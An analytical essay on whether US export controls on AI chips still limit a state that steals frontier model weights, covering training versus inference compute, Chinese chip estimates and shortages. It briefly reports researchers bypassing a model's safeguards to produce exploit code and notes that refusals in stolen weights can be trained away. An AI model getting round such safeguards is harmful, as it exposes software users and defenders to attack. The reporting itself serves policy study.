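# Do AI chip export controls still work after model weights are stolen? The deployment-scale argument and uses that need few chips

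## What do chip controls restrict, and what does a thief of model weights still need?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the tools for making them. These chip controls matter because building and running a powerful AI model both take large amounts of computing power, or compute, and a handful of companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best chips for this. But a trained model is a computer file that a spy or a dishonest employee can copy. A rival government that copied the best American model would not have to build its own, which the controls make difficult. Some policy analysts think the controls would still be worth having after such a theft, because the largest economic and military effects of AI come from running very many copies of a model at once, and the thief would still need the chips to do that. Others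 doubt that the controls achieve much even now, or point to dangerous uses that may need only a few machines.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them, called the architecture. To write a reply, a computer uses the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process, which engineers call inference. Training comes earlier and sets the weights. The computer predicts the next token throughout existing text that is trillions of tokens long, compares each prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

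Training a model is a much larger job than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, reported that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-year is one such chip running for a year. The reported training cost was $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers run many chips at once to finish sooner; 20,000 chips supply 5,000 GPU-years in three months. Using a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

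As a rule of thumb, learning from one token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing one, because the computer has to make a prediction and then work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as using it to write 30 trillion, which would take a machine writing 5,000 tokens a second about 190 years. Someone who has the weights and only wants answers from the model doesn't have to repeat the training, because the weights already contain its result.

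Running the model requires at least enough fast memory to hold its weights. RAND put the weights of 2024's frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the range of terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so two servers could hold the model. They could also work on several tasks at once, because the chips can read the weights once and apply them to a batch of separate tasks. A copy is one instance of the model working on one of these tasks, and a fleet is all the chips that an actor can use for inference at one time. A fleet of two servers can run many copies, but a public service with hundreds of millions of users needs a fleet thousands of times larger.

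### What changes hands in a theft

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only the architecture and compute for inference to use it. The architecture is a poor barrier because it is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. The remaining barrier is getting the chips to run inference.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the protections that separate the two, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests, and later analysis of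 usage for patterns of misuse. These protections run around the model, on systems the developer controls, and a person with only the weights would not install them. Training also builds refusals into the weights themselves, so a thief gets those with the file but can weaken them with further training. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that an adversary could study stolen weights to develop a competing system.

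Stealing model weights does not give the thief any hardware. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. The thief also does not get the developer's next model, so the stolen weights lose value as the developer makes progress, unless the thief can steal again or improve on what it took.

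A thief who takes the weights also misses some of the engineering know-how, though how much is uncertain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, treats this know-how as an asset separate from the weights, spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. To show its value, the study notes that better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It also notes that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The study counts methods that make models cheaper or easier to deploy as know-how, so a thief without those methods might run fewer copies on each chip than the developer does.

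Two other ways of acquiring a rival's capabilities resemble weight theft but work differently. One is distillation, in which a company trains its own "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Just Security, in a separate article, calls the technique well established and often legitimate, and says the gain from any one hostile campaign is hard to measure from outside. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The student is a new model with its own weights, so its maker still needs chips to train it, and it may gain only some of the teacher's capabilities.

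Weights can also spread through open release, when a developer publishes them for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control after doing this. Whether a model is published or stolen, the recipient has the complete file and whatever chips it already had, though a published file is available to everyone else too.

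### The chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, established these controls in a rule issued on 7 October 2022. The rule required exporters to get a licence to sell China chips above set performance levels or the equipment to make them, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying that China could use advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also cited human rights abuses.

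Those reasons apply to running models as much as to training them, but the technical thresholds focused more on training. The rule covered a chip only if it combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, and fast links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had the processing power of its best chips but slower links. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips by their processing power, both in total and relative to their size.

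Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less processing power but plenty of fast memory. This made it weak for training but good for inference, which is often limited by memory speed because the chip must repeatedly read the weights while generating text. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory itself, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, which Chinese chipmakers had largely bought abroad. By then the controls affected inference as well as training.

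Policy on finished chips then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, but in July it promised to grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200 to steer demand towards Chinese chipmakers, even though it was better than anything those chipmakers could supply.

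The same two writers consider the chip controls a failure. They argue that three years of tightening failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models and pushed China to build a cheaper system of its own. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that Chinese companies can train models people want, but much weaker evidence of how much AI China can run, because anyone with chips, in any country, can host an open-weight model.

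Rented compute was a long-standing gap in the rules. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still pay to use one in a data centre elsewhere, and National Law Review quotes BIS as admitting it was concerned that such services might undermine the 2022 rule. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced an interim rule that brings the limits on remote access to advanced chips closer to those on shipping them, to stop buyers from avoiding the shipping limits by using data centres in third countries.

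### Export controls on the models themselves

The Biden administration tried to extend the controls from chips to model weights in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a new control category for weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* says this would have been the first export control on weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS did not enforce it.

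The US government first applied a control to a model on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

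A report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic answered that several less capable models could find the same flaws, but it also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter to Anthropic from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to which the company agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

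The directive lasted 18 days and covered access to a service on Anthropic's systems. A licence requirement of that kind binds the developer and its customers, but it would not stop a thief, who would use the model without a licence or an account.

### Whether a theft has happened

As of 5 December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted at least one leak by 2024, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation.

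The absence of a confirmed theft is only modest reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice, and a government that succeeded would have strong reason to keep it secret. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December about weak protection at the two companies. The article treats theft as a risk and does not report that one has occurred.

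Stealing a frontier model's weights defeats chip controls meant to stop a rival from training such a model, because the rival gets the model without training it. The theft may not defeat controls meant to limit how much AI the rival can run, because the rival still has only the chips it had before.

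## Why would chip controls still matter after a theft?

A shortage of chips holds a thief back only if the thief wants to run a lot of AI, as a major power would. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, who led the organisation's research on compute, explained why. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought this would matter less than many people feared because the United States had far more AI chips and could put AI to work in far more places.

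### Heim's factories and virtual employees

Heim argues that chip controls are better at holding back an AI industry than at stopping one training run. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still gather enough for one important project. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many, each one costs more, and it has little capacity left for testing new ones. Similarly, a country short of chips can train a competitive model, but it will have fewer companies at the frontier, run fewer experiments, serve fewer users and have less to sell abroad.

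Heim then asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues. The number an economy can employ depends directly on its compute. He put the American compute advantage over China at roughly tenfold, though a chart in the same commentary implies a little over sixfold. With a tenfold advantage, the United States could employ about ten times as many virtual employees as China, in work ranging from drug discovery and logistics to AI research. He expects the advantage to grow, because the extra work raises productivity and speeds up innovation.

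If two countries run the same model on the same kind of chip, the one with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many virtual employees. Heim's claim that more virtual employees would make a country more powerful is a forecast, and he doesn't estimate how much the ten-millionth AI worker adds once an economy has the first million. He also says the United States benefits only if it uses its chips well.

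### Ord on the cost of running a stolen model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford considered theft directly in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, write out long chains of working before they answer, and they do better on hard questions if the operator lets them write more. The improvement comes from extra inference, so whoever runs the model needs more computing power each time they use it.

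Ord supposes that training compute levels off at about what GPT-4 needed, while the compute for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that this cost is falling about fourfold a year as methods and chips improve, so the $78 million reported for GPT-4 would shrink to about $5 million in two years. The thief would still have to pay for inference. If it used the model as widely as people use the leading ones, inference would be most of its costs and far exceed the training cost it had avoided.

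An appendix gives the arithmetic. The total compute that an AI system uses over its lifetime is roughly

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, P the compute for later rounds of training, d the number of questions the model answers and I the number of tokens in each answer. Theft saves ND and P but leaves dNI. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord suggests a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so inference overtakes the initial training after 10 billion answers. If we ignore P, theft saves a share of the total equal to D/(D + dI).

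| Questions answered | Tokens per answer | Share of total compute that theft saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 99% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1% |

Ord's formula assumes that training on a token takes as much compute as writing one. Counting each training token three times would be more accurate and would raise the last two figures to 75 and 3 percent. Either way, the argument is strong for a thief that wants to serve a whole country and very weak for one that has only a few questions. Ord notes that, in the extreme case, a developer with a single question could have the model write trillions of tokens before the answer added noticeably to the total compute.

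Theft also saves more than the formula shows, because the thief skips the experiments that came before the final training run as well as the run itself. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington research organisation, testified to Congress that the $5.6 million often quoted for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covers only the final run. The figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments.

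Ord's assumption that training compute levels off has held up badly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs and that the leading American runs since then have used about 100,000. In October 2025, Ord's *How well does RL scale?* still described the growth of initial training as stalled. In May 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's *2028* described a period of acceleration, in which models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, and AI does a growing part of the research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that account, but training compute at the frontier is no longer at GPT-4's level.

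Ord has better evidence that many recent gains come from inference. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* divides one improvement on hard mathematics problems into two parts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, added 6 percentage points at the same answer length. Letting the model reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, at 30 times the cost per use. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

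Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. A thief would benefit from some of that fall, since better chips and software would make the stolen model cheaper to run. Other savings come from newer, more efficient models, which the thief would have to build or steal separately.

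Developers can also use large amounts of inference during training, which Ord treats as a separate scenario. They have a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. After 40 days of training, it played at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead. If language models improve like this, the weights contain the results of that reasoning, and a thief gets those results without doing the computation.

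The first version of Ord's essay says that rapid growth of inference at deployment would lower the importance of securing weights. His revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), softens this to "somewhat" lower. The case for chip controls depends less on how much compute a thief saves by stealing the weights than on how much it still needs to run the model.

### From matched models to stolen ones

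Neither Ord's passage on theft nor Heim's commentary on chip controls discusses both subjects. Other defenders of the controls also write mainly about rivals that catch up without stealing weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's total resources more than they limit any single project, so a single impressive model proves little. It is about DeepSeek, which trained its own model, and the resources it discusses are mostly for training.

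Anthropic's view is closer to Heim's. It points out that companies need compute to serve customers as well as to train models, and it treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate contests from building the best model. It thinks China could make up for having slightly weaker models by using them more widely. The Chinese models it worries about come from distillation, smuggled chips and rented data centres. But Anthropic still ranks model quality as the most important contest, which fits poorly with the idea that it would matter little if a rival had an equally good model.

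Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a different case in a January 2025 essay, which 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes at length. He expected that making models smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips. If China could not get those chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. They might make that lead last, because AI can help to build better AI.

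A theft would upset this plan. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately. A comment on the post charitably reads Amodei as meaning that even then, China probably wouldn't have enough inference compute to compete. The comment applies the deployment-scale argument to theft, but in a single sentence and without numbers.

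*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument at greater length in a fictional forecast. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027, runs the model and trains it further. In August, China's national project is still moving at half the pace of the American leader, mainly because it lacks compute. China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, the leading American company has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent.

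This scenario illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, because the writers chose the outcome. The theft also helps China a lot in the story. The best Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026, and China is two months behind by August 2027. At that point, AI speeds up China's research tenfold and the American leader's 25-fold. The Americans also have a better model by then, so the number of chips doesn't fully explain the difference in pace.

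Heim's reasoning applies fairly well to theft, except that a country that steals a model can use chips for inference that it would otherwise need for training. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and would have used 30,000 of them to train its own model. If it steals a model instead, it can run 43 percent more copies, which is a small gain compared with a tenfold gap.

A country that has matched the best American model on its own can probably match the next one too, whereas a thief may have to steal again. The thief may also have to adapt the model to different hardware without all of the developer's methods.

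With these additions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The amount of work that a country can get from a given model depends mainly on the size of its fleet.
2. The largest economic and military effects of AI require a very large amount of such work.
3. Stealing a model's weights doesn't add chips to the thief's fleet.
4. Chip controls keep that fleet much smaller than it would otherwise be.

Therefore, after a theft, chip controls still deny the thief a large part of AI's largest effects.

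The safest of these premises is that stealing a model gives the thief no more chips. The argument also depends on export controls keeping the thief's stock of chips small for as long as the stolen model is worth running. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Heim himself lists serious failures of enforcement.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the largest effects require running many copies of a model. Heim supports this premise with examples of work that more AI could do, but it would fail if a modest number of copies could achieve most of what matters. The conclusion is also limited, because it compares a thief under the controls with one that has the same model and can buy all the chips it wants. The controls could therefore be worth keeping even if a theft did great damage.

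### Two reasons for restricting chips

Chip controls are meant to keep a rival from building a frontier model (the training rationale) and from running such models on a large scale (the deployment rationale).

Harithas sets out the training rationale for chip controls in his CSIS paper. He estimates that the United States has about three times as many AI chips as China, but he thinks the right measure is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the American ones, rather than national totals. He thinks it can for now, and that this will become much harder if a single model comes to need millions of chips. A theft would give China a matching model without a training cluster. If Harithas's measure is right, the theft would cancel most of the controls' value until the developer released its next model.

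Heim has sometimes described theft in these terms. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a late 2024 ChinaTalk interview with him and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, he called stealing weights a shortcut. Training may take tens of thousands of GPUs, he said, but it produces a file, and anyone who gets that file can reduce or even bypass their need for GPUs. He also said that leaks of intellectual property completely undermine the export controls. In January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, he compared stealing weights to stealing GPUs, because a thief with the weights no longer needs the GPUs.

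Taken literally, these remarks contradict the commentary he published a few months later, because restricting chips can't hold back a thief that needs none. But Heim also made the deployment case in the 2024 interview. He said a country short of chips might be able to serve one million users instead of 10 million, and a competitor with ten times the compute has in effect ten times as many AI "employees". He probably meant that a thief doesn't need the chips that trained the model but still needs chips to run it, since both remarks were about the compute used to make the weights.

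Separating the two rationales removes most of the contradiction, but Heim's remark about intellectual property is harder to reconcile. Just before it, he had been discussing what he called compute multipliers, research ideas that someone could pick up at the right party in San Francisco. Some of these ideas reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them. A method that halves the compute needed for each answer helps a thief as much as doubling its number of chips. Leaks of such ideas weaken the controls under either rationale, whereas stolen weights alone mainly defeat the training rationale.

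The boundary between training and deployment is also becoming less clear, as Heim said in the same interview. Developers use finished models to write training data and help with research, so a thief could use the stolen model to develop its successor. The stolen weights would give the thief a better starting point, but the number of chips it had would limit how fast it could progress. *AI 2027* describes roughly this scenario.

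Miller asked Heim whether the shift towards inference changed the case for the controls. He suggested that the reasons for stopping a rival from training a certain kind of system are specific threats to national security, while the reasons for limiting how much AI it can run have more to do with productivity. Heim said it depends. He noted that the new limits on high-bandwidth memory probably affected deployment more than training, but he didn't think the official documents gave this as a motive. A government that relied on the deployment argument after a theft would have to defend a policy aimed at much of a rival's economy, rather than one aimed at keeping a single dangerous system out of its hands.

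The two rationales also call for different rules. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that controls built to stop training do much less to stop inference. Because inference depends heavily on memory speed, a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of a new one. Small, scattered groups of chips unsuitable for a large training run can also serve users well. Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin reached a similar conclusion in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and urged the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, which China could still buy at the time.

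Somala also considers an American developer publishing an advanced model's weights, which would put China in much the same position as a theft would. He thinks open release moves the competition from inventing AI to spreading its use. Heim would expect the country with more chips to win that competition, but Somala thinks China may be better placed, partly because DeepSeek's models are so cheap to run. He calculates that China could run twice as much inference as the United States if it had one-fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency.

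That calculation would change after a theft. Much of DeepSeek's efficiency comes from the design of its models, and a country running a stolen American model would be using the American design. It could still gain from better software for serving the model, or use the stolen model to train a more efficient one. But it would have no reason to expect a thirtyfold advantage over the developer when running the same weights.

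### One stolen model on two fleets

Suppose the developer's country runs a model on 1,000,000 H100 chips, and a thief runs the same model on 100,000. Suppose also that the model has a trillion weights, so it fits on 16 chips, and that each group of 16 generates 5,000 tokens a second, shared among 100 copies. The real figures vary widely with the model, the software and the task, but these make the two fleets easy to compare.

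| | 1,000,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 6.25 million | 625,000 |
| Tokens written per day | 27 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| Jobs finished per day, at 1 million tokens each | 27 million | 2.7 million |
| Jobs finished per day, at 100 million tokens each | 270,000 | 27,000 |
| Time to write 100 trillion tokens | 3.7 days | 37 days |

On any single task, the model answers equally well and equally fast on both countries' fleets. A project that needs 1,000 copies of the model would occupy less than 0.2 percent of the thief's fleet, so the controls would hardly affect it.

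When a project is too big for either country to finish at once, the thief gets the same 100 trillion tokens about a month later. That delay may not matter much in drug research, but it could matter a great deal in a conflict where one side is looking for weaknesses in software and the other is trying to repair them first.

The thief has to ration ongoing work, such as serving customers or helping office staff. How much this limits the thief depends partly on how much inference each job takes. At a million tokens per job, the smaller fleet finishes 2.7 million jobs a day, which might cover the most valuable uses in a large economy. If better results take a hundred times as much reasoning, as in Ord's scenario, the fleet finishes only 27,000 jobs a day. The thief then has to turn away much more important work, even though the ratio between the fleets is still ten to one.

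A country with a tenth of the chips could also lose less than nine-tenths of the benefit, because it can drop the least useful jobs first. If the benefit grew with the square root of the number of chips, for example, the country would still get 32 percent of the larger fleet's benefit. In the 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Miller thought the Chinese government was already choosing in this way by favouring industrial uses of AI over consumer ones. He also saw a drawback, because developers learn a lot from consumer and business users and China would miss some of that.

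Heim's hope that the advantage compounds also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If ten times as many AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, the country with the larger fleet would soon have models far better than the stolen one. But even *AI 2027*, which predicts enormous effects from AI research, assumes a much smaller speedup at first. In its scenario, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer speed up the leading company's progress only fourfold, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks.

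## Does a shortage of chips in fact limit how widely a country can use AI?

China is short of AI chips, yet hundreds of millions of people there use AI. The shortage mainly limits heavy use, such as software agents that work on a task for hours. In 2026 several Chinese companies rationed access to their best models or turned new customers away. This supports the deployment-scale argument, but export controls explain only part of the shortage. The evidence is also much better for economic uses of AI than for military ones.

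### How many chips does China have?

Researchers usually compare countries' chip fleets in H100 equivalents. They add up the arithmetic a country's chips can do per second and divide by what one H100 can do. The chart in Heim's RAND commentary of May 2025 gives the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

Later estimates vary with the chips they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses data on chip sales, company accounts and spending. It finds that at the end of 2025 five American companies owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, or about 14 to 1. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips have gone since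 2022. It puts 72 percent of the compute in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or about 7 to 1.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies could use in early 2026, wherever it is.

| Where the chips come from | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
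| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents, so the rest of the world had about six times as many as China. Given the range for China's total, the true figure could be anywhere from three to ten times as many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used about half of them for inference.

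These estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch. Information about Chinese data centres is also poor. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds, since they cover only verified systems.

H100 equivalents also understate China's capacity for inference. By this measure, the 1.5 million H20 chips that China bought before April 2025 count as only 224,000 H100s, but according to ChinaTalk, an H20 may serve users better than an H100. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise to about 4.1 million and the gap would shrink to about 4 to 1.

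ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* starts from the work the chips do. It estimates that all inference in China, from chatbots to video recommendations, kept about 237,000 H100 equivalents busy. After allowing for quiet hours and adding chips for training, it estimates that China would need at least 558,000. The article reaches the same total of 2.8 million only by assuming that a fifth of China's chips are working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if the share were 10 percent and 1.9 million if it were 30 percent, so the agreement between the two counts is weak evidence that either is right.

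### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

The argument depends on how many chips China would have under a different policy. A large gap between American and Chinese chip holdings doesn't show that the controls work, since American companies might own far more chips even without the controls.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, models two policies. Under the "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The table shows the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

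| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The strict policy doubles the gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. If American compute were the same under both policies, China would have about 40 percent less compute in 2027 under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy. By 2030, it would have 40 percent less if Chinese chipmakers did well and 70 percent less if they did badly. The number of copies of a stolen model that a thief could run would fall by about the same percentage. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

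IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated how much compute the United States and China would each gain from chips added in 2026 alone. The United States would gain 31 times as much as China if the US government banned all AI chip sales to China and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a weaker version of its best chip, the advantage would fall below 4 to 1. In IFP's most extreme export scenario, China would gain slightly more than the United States. The 31-to-1 figure is an upper limit because no real policy stops all smuggling. Still, the estimates suggest that sales rules could greatly change how fast China adds compute.

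China's own production is the other main uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even under very generous assumptions, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI says Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia would have about 100 times as much raw computing power. The gap for running models may be smaller, because inference depends heavily on memory.

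### Signs of shortage in China

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that K3 beat leading American models on some benchmarks. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly reached its capacity, and many users found the model slower than its American rivals. If Heim is right, we should expect cases like this, where a company matches the best models but can't serve everyone who wants to use its own.

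Other companies have had similar trouble. An essay from the Asia Society, which favours tighter controls, reports that demand overwhelmed Zhipu's (Z.AI's) servers after it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025. The company cut daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier level. The essay also cites DeepSeek's frequent service failures. In November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, some DeepSeek users reached a new daily limit in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum length of text a user could enter to about 40,000 characters.

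All of these are limits on deployment. DeepSeek's limits are the hardest to interpret, because a company may also restrict a free service to prepare customers for a paid one, and some people speculated that DeepSeek planned to do so.

The evidence about new models mostly concerns training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, and the new American limits on rented compute could delay it into 2027. A thief would avoid these delays for the stolen model but would still face them when training its successors.

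Training and deployment also compete for the same chips. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) describes Chinese labs that release new models more slowly because of limited compute and look to applications for growth. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, paid services and free chat. Stealing a model would ease that choice by reducing the need for training.

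### Cheap chips in 2024, scarce chips in 2026

Two years earlier, rental prices seemed to suggest that chips were not scarce in China. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that four small Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each for about $6 an hour, less than such servers cost in the United States. If the controls had made chips scarce, rents should have been higher in China.

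ChinaTalk gives two explanations for the surplus, drawn from Chinese journalists. Companies and local governments had rushed to buy chips they didn't know how to use, and many sat in scattered, poorly run data centres. Many companies had also stopped training their own models before demand for inference grew enough to use the spare capacity. By one estimate, Chinese AI data centres used only 32 percent of their available chip-hours in the first half of 2024. Industry experts expected the surplus to end around mid-2025.

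China's surplus of AI compute has ended, at least for good chips. Huxiu's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026) cites an official research institute's finding that demand for AI compute in China grew 417 percent in a year, while supply grew only 128 percent. Near Beijing, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). Rents rose outside China too, so the controls can't be the only cause.

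Some chips still sit idle. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* cites an industry executive who describes a simultaneous surplus and shortage, because the spare chips are often the wrong type or in the wrong place. A government that has stolen a model might be able to use these idle chips. If it could raise the share of its chips in use from 20 to 40 percent, it could run twice as many copies of the model without importing more chips.

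Demand has grown partly because each task now takes more computing. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that daily use in China reached about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level six months earlier, and that one complex job for an AI agent can use millions of tokens. If the need for inference chips had grown as fast, ChinaTalk's figure of 237,000 busy chips would have risen to about 950,000. At the 55 percent utilisation ChinaTalk assumes for inference chips, China would need about 1.7 million chips to do that work. More efficient models would reduce that number, but if demand keeps growing this fast, a country with ample chips could run short within months.

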